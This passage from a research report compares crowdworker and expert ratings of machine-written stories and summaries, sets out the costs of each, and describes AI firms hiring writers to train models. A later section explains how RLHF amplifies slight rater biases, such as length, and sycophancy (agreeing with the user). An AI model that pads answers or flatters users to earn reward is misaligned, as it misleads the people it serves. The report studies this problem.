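log(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the share of questions that the worker gets right. (This simple version assumes that a worker is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no.) A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% worker therefore outvotes five 60% workers but not six. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero, and the answers of someone who is usually wrong count in reverse.

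Snow and colleagues estimated these weights by comparing workers' answers with a small set of expert answers. The weights raised accuracy by 4.0% on average on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4% on a task about the order of events. For the emotion scores, a similar correction increased the correlation with experts by only 0.6%.

Researchers usually have no expert answers to check against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several people may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

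1. Take a first guess at every answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and calculate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method works best when each rater answers many questions. In Karpinska's experiments, most workers rated only one or two stories, far too few to estimate a worker's error rate.

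A more serious problem is that the method estimates raters' reliability from how much they agree with each other. If most workers miss a broken plot, the method will give less weight to the few who notice it. The simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, described in the last section, fooled a method of this kind for the same reason.

### How many ratings one story needs

For scores on a scale, researchers usually ask how reliable an average is. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between stories. The rest, 1 − r, comes from the raters. If n people rate each story, their errors partly cancel, and the raters' share of the variation shrinks to (1 − r) / n. The reliability of the average is therefore

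R = r / (r + (1 − r) / n) = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

Researchers often aim for an R of about 0.8, which takes 36 raters per story if r is 0.1, 16 if r is 0.2, and six if r is 0.4.

Chhun and colleagues reported the reliability of the average of three workers for each of their six questions, so we can use the formula in reverse to work out how reliable one worker was.

| Question | Average of three workers | One worker | Workers needed for 0.8 |
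|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.24 | 13 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.22 | 15 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.15 | 24 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.11 | 31 |
| Average of the six | 0.40 | 0.18 | 18 |

About 18% of the variation in a typical single rating came from the story and the other 82% from the rater. That 18% share is similar to the alphas on Karpinska's first day, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Chhun and colleagues took more care than most. They admitted only Masters workers from five English-speaking countries, rejected any rating made in under 30 seconds, and asked workers to name the first character mentioned.

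The figures for coherence and relevance are very uncertain. The reliability of the three-worker average for coherence could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.48, so reaching 0.8 might take anywhere from 13 to 108 workers. At the $0.28 paid per task, 18 workers per story would have cost about $5,300 before fees, compared with about $890 for three.

Clearer questions can reduce the number of raters needed. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 200 very short stories after marking which parts of each story served as elements such as the opening situation, the disruption and the attempt to fix it. When they judged whether the events in a story were connected, the reliability of their average rating was 0.67. That corresponds to about 0.40 for one rater, so six raters would be enough to reach 0.8. When they judged whether the story was logical, the reliability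 of the average was only 0.36, and 22 raters would be needed.

Some of that disagreement came from different readings of the same sentence. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One rater called this illogical because Evan could afford nothing. Another assumed he had left the bicycle money at home but still had his usual cash.

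Researchers who only want to compare two programs don't need reliable scores for individual stories, so their money is better spent on rating more stories than on collecting more ratings of each. If a single worker's ratings have a reliability of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of a program's average is about 0.057 with three ratings each for 200 stories. With one rating each for 600 stories, which costs the same, it is 0.049. This assumes that the ratings are otherwise independent, which is doubtful in Chhun's data, where three workers supplied more than 78% of them.

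Small differences between programs still take many ratings to detect. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a one-point difference between two translation programs on a 100-point scale would take 10,000 perfect judgements.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The reliability formula counts a shared bias, such as a preference for longer stories, as a real difference between stories. To see how close an average comes to the right score, researchers have to separate bias from noise:

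expected squared error = bias² + variance / n.

Only the second part shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a crowd scores a type of story half a point too high, and individual workers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, while experts have no bias and a standard deviation of 0.8. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either group's bias.

| Raters per story | Workers' expected squared error | Experts' expected squared error |
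|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.0064 |

Four workers do slightly better than one expert, as in the headline study. But it takes 21 workers to beat two experts, and no number of workers can beat three experts, because the workers' error never falls below 0.25.

If the aim is to predict which stories general readers will enjoy, though, the experts may be the biased group.

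A bias changes which program wins only if it differs between the programs. Suppose program A's stories deserve an average of 3.4 and program B's deserve 3.1. If workers add half a point to both, A still leads by 0.3. If they add 0.5 to B's stories because the prose is smoother, and only 0.1 to A's, B wins by 3.6 to 3.5. With 100 ratings of each program, a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, the gap would be about six standard errors, and the researcher would be almost certain, wrongly, that B's stories are better.

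This has probably happened in machine translation. Gehrmann and colleagues report that people who gave each translation a single overall score often ranked human translations below machine ones. When experts marked individual errors instead, the human translations ranked higher.

### Workers and experts on the same summaries

*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) gives an example of this kind of bias. Experts at the Text Analysis Conference, which compares summarisation systems, had already scored summaries on a scale of 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu had two Mechanical Turk workers score each summary from eight of the systems, at a total cost of $55.

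System F was a deliberately simple baseline that copied the first sentences of the most recent news article. These are the scores for overall quality:

| System | Experts | Workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 1.87 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 1.94 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 2.01 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 1.95 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 2.28 |
| F (baseline) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 3.42 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 2.25 |
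| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 2.55 |

The workers scored most systems about two points higher than the experts did. They still ranked the seven systems other than the baseline in the same order as the experts, except that they swapped D and E, which were 0.04 apart. But they scored the baseline 3.4 points higher than the experts did, which moved it from sixth place to first.

A journalist had written the baseline's sentences, and both groups gave it the highest score for language. The workers apparently let the good writing affect their judgement of the whole summary. Averaging more of their ratings would not have revealed the 1.5-point lead that the experts gave system A.

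The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who saw two expert summaries for comparison but never the original articles. The workers' scores were also noisy, and two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work because the workers had finished in under 25 seconds. Raising the pay from 7 to 10 cents made the results worse, perhaps because it attracted people who were more interested in the money.

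The experts were not perfectly consistent either. Some systems had submitted identical summaries, and when an expert scored the same summary twice, the two scores matched only 119 times out of 226.

The largest comparison, *SummEval* (2020), gave a more puzzling result. It had five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rate summaries that 16 programs had written of 100 news articles. The workers earned about $12 an hour and had at least 10,000 approved tasks each. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation, two in academic papers and one in a student thesis. Everyone rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article.

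The workers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49. The experts at first agreed less, at 0.41. After they reviewed the scores on which they had differed by more than two points, alpha rose to 0.71. Some of this improvement must have come from the experts seeing each other's scores, although the researchers encouraged them to stay critical.

The correlation between the workers' average scores and the experts' was close to zero, even though the workers' averages had good estimated reliability. Alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, so the formula above gives the average of five workers a reliability of about 0.83. One well-written, comprehensive summary received top marks from the experts and average marks from the workers.

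The workers' scores showed much the same pattern on all four questions, and the researchers suggest that a general impression of the summary may have shaped every answer. That can't fully explain a correlation near zero, because a careful reader's general impression should still partly match the experts' view. The workers may have relied on something that experts ignore, or many may have barely read the articles.

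Later researchers have mostly preferred the experts' ratings. *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduces an automatic measure of summary quality, plots the same scores and relies on the experts' ratings alone. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that the experts agreed with one another far more than the workers did when ranking the programs by relevance.

Raters can agree more when the question is simpler. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) broke reference summaries into single facts and asked raters whether a new summary contained each one. Alpha rose to 0.76. Nobody can write such a list for a story, because a good story doesn't have to contain any particular facts. But raters could answer narrow questions about stories, such as whether a character who dies comes back later.

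### What each rating costs now

A fair price comparison includes pay for the time both groups need to read the text. The estimates below use 250 words a minute for reading and 38 seconds for the four questions, as before. A 150-word story takes 74 seconds to read and rate, and a 1,500-word story takes 6 minutes 38 seconds.

General readers earned about $15 an hour on Prolific in Chakrabarty and colleagues' 2025 study, and Xu and Malkin paid the same that year. Hourly figures for expert raters are harder to find. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 to compare two passages of up to 450 words and explain their choice. Reading both takes up to four minutes, so if the explanation took five more, the writers earned about $50 an hour. The freelancers who judged texts for RankGen in 2022 earned $25 an hour. The table uses both rates and leaves out platform fees.

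| Raters for 200 stories | 150-word stories | 1,500-word stories | Expected squared error in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workers per story, $15 an hour | $247 | $1,327 | 0.61 |
| One expert, $25 an hour | $103 | $553 | 0.64 |
| One expert, $50 an hour | $206 | $1,106 | 0.64 |
| Ten workers, $15 an hour | $617 | $3,317 | 0.39 |
| Three experts, $25 an hour | $308 | $1,658 | 0.21 |
| Three experts, $50 an hour | $617 | $3,317 | 0.21 |

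One expert costs less than four workers at either rate and is almost as accurate. For the price of three experts at $50 an hour, a researcher could hire ten workers, but the expected squared error would be nearly twice as high. Four workers would be a better buy than one expert only if the expert charged more than about $60 an hour.

The crowd does better if the workers have no bias. Both groups' errors then shrink as the number of ratings grows, so the better choice is the group that reduces noise more for the same money. With standard deviations of 1.2 for workers and 0.8 for experts, one expert rating is worth 1.44 / 0.64, or 2.25, worker ratings. An expert who charges $25 an hour costs 1.7 times as much as a worker and is the better buy. At $50 an hour the expert costs 3.3 times as much, and the crowd is better.

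These prices assume that every worker reads the whole story. Discarding 42% of the ratings, as Karpinska and colleagues did on average, would raise the workers' price to about $26 per hour of usable work, roughly what the cheaper experts cost. Prolific would probably do better than Mechanical Turk did in 2021. Even before discards, the workers in Karpinska's study cost only somewhat less than the experts, at $144 against $187.50 or $262.50.

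A longer story raises the cost of crowdworker and expert ratings by the same proportion, but it gives crowdworkers a stronger reason to skim. Hiring more of them won't help if they all skip the same part.

Detailed expert work can cost far more than these estimates. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a procedure for finding factual errors in reports generated from data. It produced high agreement, but checking each 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. The next section covers AI companies' rates for professional writers.

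### Preference data on a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget for preference data could buy many comparisons from crowdworkers or a few from experts. Nobody seems to have published a study that spends the same budget each way and compares the resulting models, but there is some evidence on the effect of collecting more comparisons.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, tested how performance changed as more data was added. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. This suggests that even a very large amount of uncurated data adds little, but the experiment didn't compare experts with crowdworkers.

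The same project offers a middle way between the two groups. Fewer than 20 trained annotators judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair. The team estimated the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, although some researchers did part of the annotation without pay. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the $7.50 that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid a trained writer per comparison.

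Developers can also save money by choosing carefully which pairs people judge. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared several ways of picking pairs. A method that chose pairs for the information they would add gave the best data when the budget was small, but a different method produced better rankings when the budget was practically unlimited.

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports a similar saving on data from Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers estimated how the votes would change if the site showed different types of model equally often. They needed 37% to 48% fewer labels for an equally precise estimate when they chose which comparisons to label as they went along instead of choosing at random.

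These savings would apply to either group of raters, so they don't settle which group to hire. That depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to learn. In Chakrabarty's first round, trained writers chose the machine's passage 27% of the time and general readers chose it 57% of the time. If the two groups' choices on any particular pair were otherwise unrelated, a general reader would agree with a trained writer in

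0.27 × 0.57 + 0.73 × 0.43 = 47% of pairs.

By Sheng and colleagues' formula, when raters are right less than half the time, their majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. A developer who wants a model to write what trained writers admire would therefore gain nothing by replacing one writer with several general readers. A developer who wants to please general readers would likewise waste money on trained writers, since a trained writer would predict a general reader's choice only 47% of the time. The real agreement may be somewhat higher, since both groups probably recognise some of the same bad passages.

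A direct test would be affordable. At five minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, $3,000 would buy 2,400 comparisons from general readers, or 400 from trained writers at $7.50 each. Researchers could train one reward model on each set and test both on new pairs that large panels from both groups had judged. If the model trained on general readers' choices matched the writers' panel as often as the other model did, the extra comparisons would have made up for the lower agreement. If it matched only the general readers' panel well, more of their comparisons would not bring it closer to the writers' judgement.

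## What do AI companies hire professional writers to do?

AI companies hire professional writers to show models what good writing looks like and to point out flaws in the models' own attempts. The writers produce sample answers, compare and edit machine drafts, explain their judgements, and write the checklists that companies use to score later drafts. Job listings since 2024 have offered them $40 to $150 an hour, roughly three to ten times what general readers earn on Prolific. Those rates are often high for simple ratings, but the writers mostly do other work.

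Nearly all public information about this work comes from job listings and interviews with workers. These give a good picture of the tasks and pay but reveal little about the quality of the data.

### From open platforms to recruiting firms

Scale AI, Surge AI and similar firms employed thousands of people to write what a helpful assistant would say and to grade ChatGPT's answers, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge. Scale, Surge and Mercor recruit people first and then assign them to a client's project, whereas on Mechanical Turk anyone who passed a requester's filters could take a task.

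Quartz reported that Scale AI posted a job called "AI training for creative writers" in May 2023. According to Rest of World's *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets* (2023), Scale AI and its rival Appen wanted people to write original short stories, partly to fill gaps in languages such as Japanese and Hindi. Scale AI offered a standard Japanese data worker $13.98 an hour and paid expert writers more.

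Mercor started in 2023 as a service that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, and by 2025 it was valued at $10 billion. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

According to the Verge feature, chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. They improved faster at programming, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A computer can't test an advertisement or a short story this way, so AI companies paid professionals to write down criteria for good work.

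### Who the listings ask for

In 2024, Mercor advertised for creative writers, authors and screenwriters to judge chatbots' creative writing. It posted a listing titled *Fiction Writer* in 2025 and one titled *Writing Expert* in 2026. A second version of the 2026 listing, on the jobs site Mediabistro, has a higher top pay rate. *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a January 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, gives Mercor's pay rate for poets.

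The AI developer xAI has also advertised for writers under its own name, with listings for a *Writing Specialist* and a *Model Behavior Tutor*. The tutor job is for someone with a sense of "style, taste and aesthetics".

| Date | Recruiter and role | Pay per hour | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mercor, writer | $50 | Work as a creative writer, author or screenwriter |
| 2025 | Mercor, fiction writer | $50 | Two years and a published portfolio |
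| Early 2026 | Mercor, poet | Up to $150 | Not reported |
| 2026 | Mercor, writing expert | $75–100, or $75–150 on Mediabistro | Ten years or more, preferably with awards |
| Closed by August 2026 | xAI, writing specialist | $40–125 | Depends on the type of writing |
| Undated | xAI, tutor in style and taste | $50–70 | Not reported |

Mercor's higher rates came with much higher requirements, so the table doesn't show that the same writer could earn more in 2026 than in 2024.

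xAI's requirements are the most demanding. Fiction writers must meet two of five conditions, such as a novel deal with a major publisher, sales of more than 50,000 copies, or ten stories in outlets like *The New Yorker*. Screenwriters need two produced feature films, according to The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters*, which mocked the company for asking this much when its pay started at $40.

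xAI also wants poets who have mastered traditional forms, from haiku to villanelle, and it tells those who publish mainly free verse not to apply. Much of the poetry in today's literary magazines is free verse, so this rule excludes many prize-winning poets. If the poets xAI hired then judged Grok's poems (Grok is the company's chatbot), their judgements would probably lean toward rhyme and metre. A company that chooses its experts is also choosing a taste.

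A publication record shows that someone can write, but not that they can judge other people's writing consistently. Mercor partly deals with this in its 2026 listing by also accepting editors, literary agents, manuscript readers and critics, who judge writing for a living. It accepts memoir ghostwriters too, whereas xAI rejects any claim that an applicant can't prove publicly or that a confidentiality agreement covers, which would exclude many ghostwriters.

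### Five kinds of work

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story about a funeral where the wrong body turns up. A professional writer could help train the model on this request in five ways.

| Work | What the writer does | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model answer | Writes the funeral story | A request and a good reply for the model to imitate |
| Comparison | Reads two machine stories and picks the better one | One item of preference data |
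| Edit | Rewrites a machine story | The story before and after |
| Scoring guide | Lists what a good story on this subject would do | A checklist for scoring any number of stories |
| Explanation | Describes what is wrong with a machine story | A written critique |

A comparison is the quickest of these and gives the least information. It shows which story the writer preferred, but not whether the reason was the ending, the dialogue or a single bad joke. An edit is more informative because it shows where the writer thought the fault was. The company can also treat an edit as a comparison, with the writer's version preferred and the machine's rejected. xAI's specialists "label, annotate, and refine" Grok's text, and Mercor's 2026 listing describes similar editing of articles, essays, stories and novels.

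The writers' explanations resemble an editor's or teacher's notes. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter and novelist, told CBS News (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, 2026) that she looks at structure, characterisation and clumsy transitions, as she would with a beginner's work. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a former car journalist, critiques a model's attempts at news articles. Journalists also do less literary work. According to Nieman Lab, Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors pay people by the hour to draft test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of answers.

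Scoring guides, often called rubrics, are the newest of the five and the least familiar to most writers. Katya, a former freelance journalist whom Dzieza interviewed under a false name, joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing rubrics. Each person invented a question that a user might ask, wrote the ideal answer, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took several hours.

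A guide for the funeral story might look like this, with points that the writer has chosen:

| Criterion | Points | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is between 500 and 700 words long | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals the mix-up through what people do | 3 | No | Yes |
| Keeps the widow's behaviour believable | 3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids stock phrases about grief | 2 | Yes | No |
| Has an ending that changes how an earlier scene reads | 3 | No | Yes |
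| Score out of 12 | | 6 | 7 |

A story's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, so story A gets 50% and story B 58%. A person or a language model can check a story against the list. Mercor's *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* page tells applicants that their standards will "become the rubric" for grading AI models.

The guide makes the writer's judgement explicit, but the judgement is still partly taste. A writer who cared more about the widow and gave that line five points instead of three would score story A at 8 out of 14 and story B at 7. A writer may also leave out of the guide whatever is hard to put into words, such as whether the story is funny.

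This appeals to the company because it pays the writer only once. If a guide takes three hours at $45 an hour, the writer earns $135. If a model judge then uses the guide to score 1,000 stories, the writer's pay comes to 13.5 cents per story, less than the 20 cents Karpinska and colleagues paid a crowdworker for one rating. That doesn't count the cost of running the model judge or any mistakes it makes.

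### Hours, secrecy and supervision

xAI offered something close to an office job, with fixed hours from 9:00 to 5:30. Mercor hires independent contractors who set their own schedules, and it reserves the right to end a project early. Palmer works about 30 hours a week and Valdes-Dapena 20 to 30. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, according to an extract that Longreads published. At $75 to $100 an hour, that would take 23 to 31 hours a week.

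The writers often don't know whose model they are training. CBS News reports that job postings usually leave out the developer's name and that workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", but a lawyer who did similar work told the Wall Street Journal that one of her Mercor projects was for OpenAI. Most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked for false names because they feared retaliation.

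The recruiting firms check people more closely than Mechanical Turk did. At Mercor, an AI called Melvin interviews applicants, and it asked Katya specific questions about her CV. She also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. After she finished a task, other workers reviewed it.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The company benefits from appearing selective because it sells the quality of its workers, and its acceptance rate depends as much on how many people apply as on how high its standard is. Mercor pays up to $600 for a successful referral, which encourages people to spread its advertisements widely.

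Neither xAI's listing for writing specialists nor Mercor's for writing experts describes any test of judgement, such as whether an applicant would choose the same story again a month later or agree with other experts. The firms may test this after hiring. If they don't, they are checking only credentials and attendance, which earlier studies of crowdworkers found to be weak evidence of good judgement.

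### Cutting corners

Some hired experts also use chatbots when they are not supposed to, so the client gets a chatbot's judgement instead of a professional's. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. She gave no number, and the company may not have caught everyone who did it.

Paying by the hour should at least remove the main reason Mechanical Turk workers rushed. The company then has to worry mainly about people pretending to work, which is presumably why Mercor uses time-tracking software.

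But a company can bring back the incentive to rush by limiting the time for each task. A freelance communications worker told Bianet about such a change, which gave people less time per task and no pay if they overran.

Insecure work can also make people tired. A few days after Katya's first project ended, Mercor offered her another, rating chatbots' conversations with real users. The offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. She accepted at once and worked until she had to sleep, because she was afraid the work would disappear again. Her ratings were probably less careful at the end of that night than at the start, though nobody seems to have measured this among hired writers.

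### What the writers think of it

Some writers are glad to have the work. Valdes-Dapena, who lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years, finds the critiques challenging and thinks they have improved his own writing. He worries that AI will cost journalists their jobs but doesn't believe that refusing to help would stop it. Palmer enjoys watching the models improve and would rather have good people train them, although she knows that some screenwriters see the work as crossing a picket line. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

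Katya was more bitter. ChatGPT had cost her a job in content marketing, and she felt that Mercor was inviting her to teach a model to do the same job badly. She still liked the work and said it felt like having a real job. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

A screenwriter told Dzieza that the work was "the gig economy to the very extreme". Dzieza argues that each job lasts only until the models can do it, and so predicts that experts will eventually run out of skills to sell. There is little public evidence on how long writers keep getting work.

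Laura Kittel, an academic, also disputed Mercor's contract because she thought it gave an unnamed client free use of her past and future papers. When she tried to change it, Melvin replied by email that she couldn't. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the contract covers only material that workers choose to use on a project.

Lower-paid workers in the industry also seem to complain about pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man called John who tested and graded chatbot answers for a Scale AI platform, starting at $15 an hour, and complained of unpaid work. He did general grading, so his case is weak evidence of how the firms treat novelists.

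### What companies don't disclose

No AI company is known to have published how much of any model's training data came from professional writers. xAI's listing shows that it wanted writers to improve Grok, but not how many it hired or what share of Grok's training data they produced. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, and told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Both figures include doctors, lawyers and many other professions, so they are little help in estimating the number of writers.

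Even a count of the writers wouldn't show how much their work influences the model. Suppose 1% of those 30,000 people are writers who work 25 hours a week. In their combined 7,500 hours a week, they could make 90,000 comparisons at five minutes each or write 2,500 scoring guides at three hours each. The guides might influence the model more, because a company could use each one to score thousands of drafts.

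Without the companies' records, an outsider who notices that a new chatbot writes better stories can't tell whether hired novelists deserve the credit.

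## Which judgements are used to train models to write well, and with what results?

Researchers at universities and at companies such as Alibaba and Salesforce have described in detail how they train models to write or to judge writing. They typically collect a few thousand expert judgements at most and get the rest of their data from readers' votes, published fiction and other language models. Reward models trained on experts' choices or edits agree with experts in about two thirds to three quarters of comparisons. Each source of judgements also has its own biases, which training tends to exaggerate.

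### How a small lean becomes a large one

A reward model learns how often people prefer one text to another. Training then pushes the writing model to produce whatever scores highest, rather than to match those frequencies, so a feature that raters prefer slightly more than half the time can end up in nearly every text.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else from them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it will score the longer answer higher by log(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23. Developers usually also penalise the writing model for drifting too far from how it wrote before. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

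new odds of writing the longer answer = old odds × e^(0.23 / λ).

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set the penalty strength λ at 0.04. If training reached the best possible result at that setting, a model that used to write the longer answer half the time would write it 99.7% of the time. With a penalty three times as strong, it would still do so 87% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that result, but it moves in that direction.

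Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the problem more generally. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Early in training, a feature becomes more common if the texts that have it score higher on average than the texts that don't. If a share p of the model's texts have the feature, that share grows in proportion to

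p × (1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it).

They studied one feature, agreement with what the user already believes. Gaps in score were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. The same rule would apply to smooth prose if raters reward it, although they didn't test that.

Singhal's team traced a preference for length, measured in tokens, through every step of training. They used Llama-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and three sets of paired answers to questions and requests. People judged the pairs in the first set. In the second, votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, determined which answer was better. For the third, a model was told to write one good and one bad answer, so nobody had to judge them.

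| | People's judgements | Website votes | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

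For the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On the human-judged data, these answers scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a longer target length. On the human-judged data, the model trained this way beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the real rewards. The results were just as close on the other two sets. However, language models judged the answers, and they may also favour long ones. Length can't be the whole explanation either, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

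The smallest preference for longer answers in the data went with the largest increase in length. A likely reason is that people's judgements were hard to predict. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of them correctly, six points better than always picking the longer answer. Its predictions were close to even on most of its training examples, and its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. This suggests that a shared bias is more dangerous when ratings are noisy, because the noise hides the subtler things that raters respond to and leaves length as the easiest pattern to learn.

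These experiments are three years old and involve a small model answering questions. The strength of the effect also varies, and *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports correlations between length and reward of only 0.18 to 0.39 on conversations that Anthropic had collected. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), other researchers have since confirmed that crowdsourced preference data is skewed towards length, and that controlling for length substantially changes which models rank highest.

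### Correcting for length

An obvious remedy is to drop pairs until the longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this, with mixed results:

- **Website votes.** The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new model wrote shorter answers than it had before training, and still beat the normally trained model 57% of the time.
- **People's judgements.** The correlation disappeared, but so did most of the reward model's skill. Its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
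- **Generated pairs.** The correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62.

Balancing therefore helps only if the judgements reflect something besides length that the reward model can learn. The votes on technical answers did, perhaps because only some of the answers solved the problem.

Corrections can also go too far, since people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 test of two such corrections. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where people preferred the longer answer. As the paper's title suggests, correcting one bias can also push training towards another, such as a bias for overconfidence, agreement with the user, invented supporting details or extra blank space.

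### Screenwriters' choices

The most ambitious published attempt to train a model to write stories using expert comparisons is Alibaba's *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. For each pair, they saw the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, then chose the better continuation without explaining why.

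The researchers wanted a reward model that would analyse both stories before choosing, so they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply the missing reasons. Gemini judged each pair twice, once in each order, and they kept its reasoning only if it agreed with the screenwriters both times. This left about 1,400 pairs, so Gemini agreed with the screenwriters in both orders on at most 35% of the pairs. Two independent random guesses would both match the screenwriters' choice 25% of the time.

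The new reward model first learned to imitate those 1,400 analyses. It then judged the remaining pairs, receiving +1 for each correct choice and −1 for each wrong one, with larger penalties for confident mistakes. The researchers also added pairs on which several language models had all chosen the same story, regardless of the order in which the two stories were shown.

They tested the new reward model on another 500 pairs that screenwriters had judged. It matched the screenwriters' choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A conventional reward model, which gives a score without any reasoning, matched it 54.1% of the time.

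They then trained a larger model to write stories that the reward model preferred. Human judges compared its stories with Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 300 new prompts, and the trained model won 59.1% of the comparisons, tied 15.5% and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of the time against an otherwise identical model trained with the conventional reward model. This is good evidence that training with a more accurate reward model produces better stories. Nobody trained a third version on crowdworkers' choices, so the results don't show who the raters should be.

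It is also unclear how much the screenwriters contributed. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs with screenwriters' labels, but according to an appendix, the training preferences came from models such as Gemini and Claude. If the appendix is right, the screenwriters' main contribution may have been the 500 test pairs.

### Writers' edits

When raters compare two bad stories, they still pick one as better, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. Editing avoids this problem because the writer's version should be better than the draft. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions of them, from a collection of 1,282. The paragraphs were 150 to 400 words long, and writers made about eight edits to each. Every paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before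 and after editing.

Their best reward model was trained on both the pairs and the scores. The researchers tested it on 4,729 judgements from five earlier collections and compared it with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and the AI detector Pangram. The table shows how often each picked the text that people had preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs to judge | Who had judged them | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
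|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 pairs of human and machine text | Experts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 144 pairs of long texts, all machine or mixed | Experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| 1,206 pairs from the editing project | Experts | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
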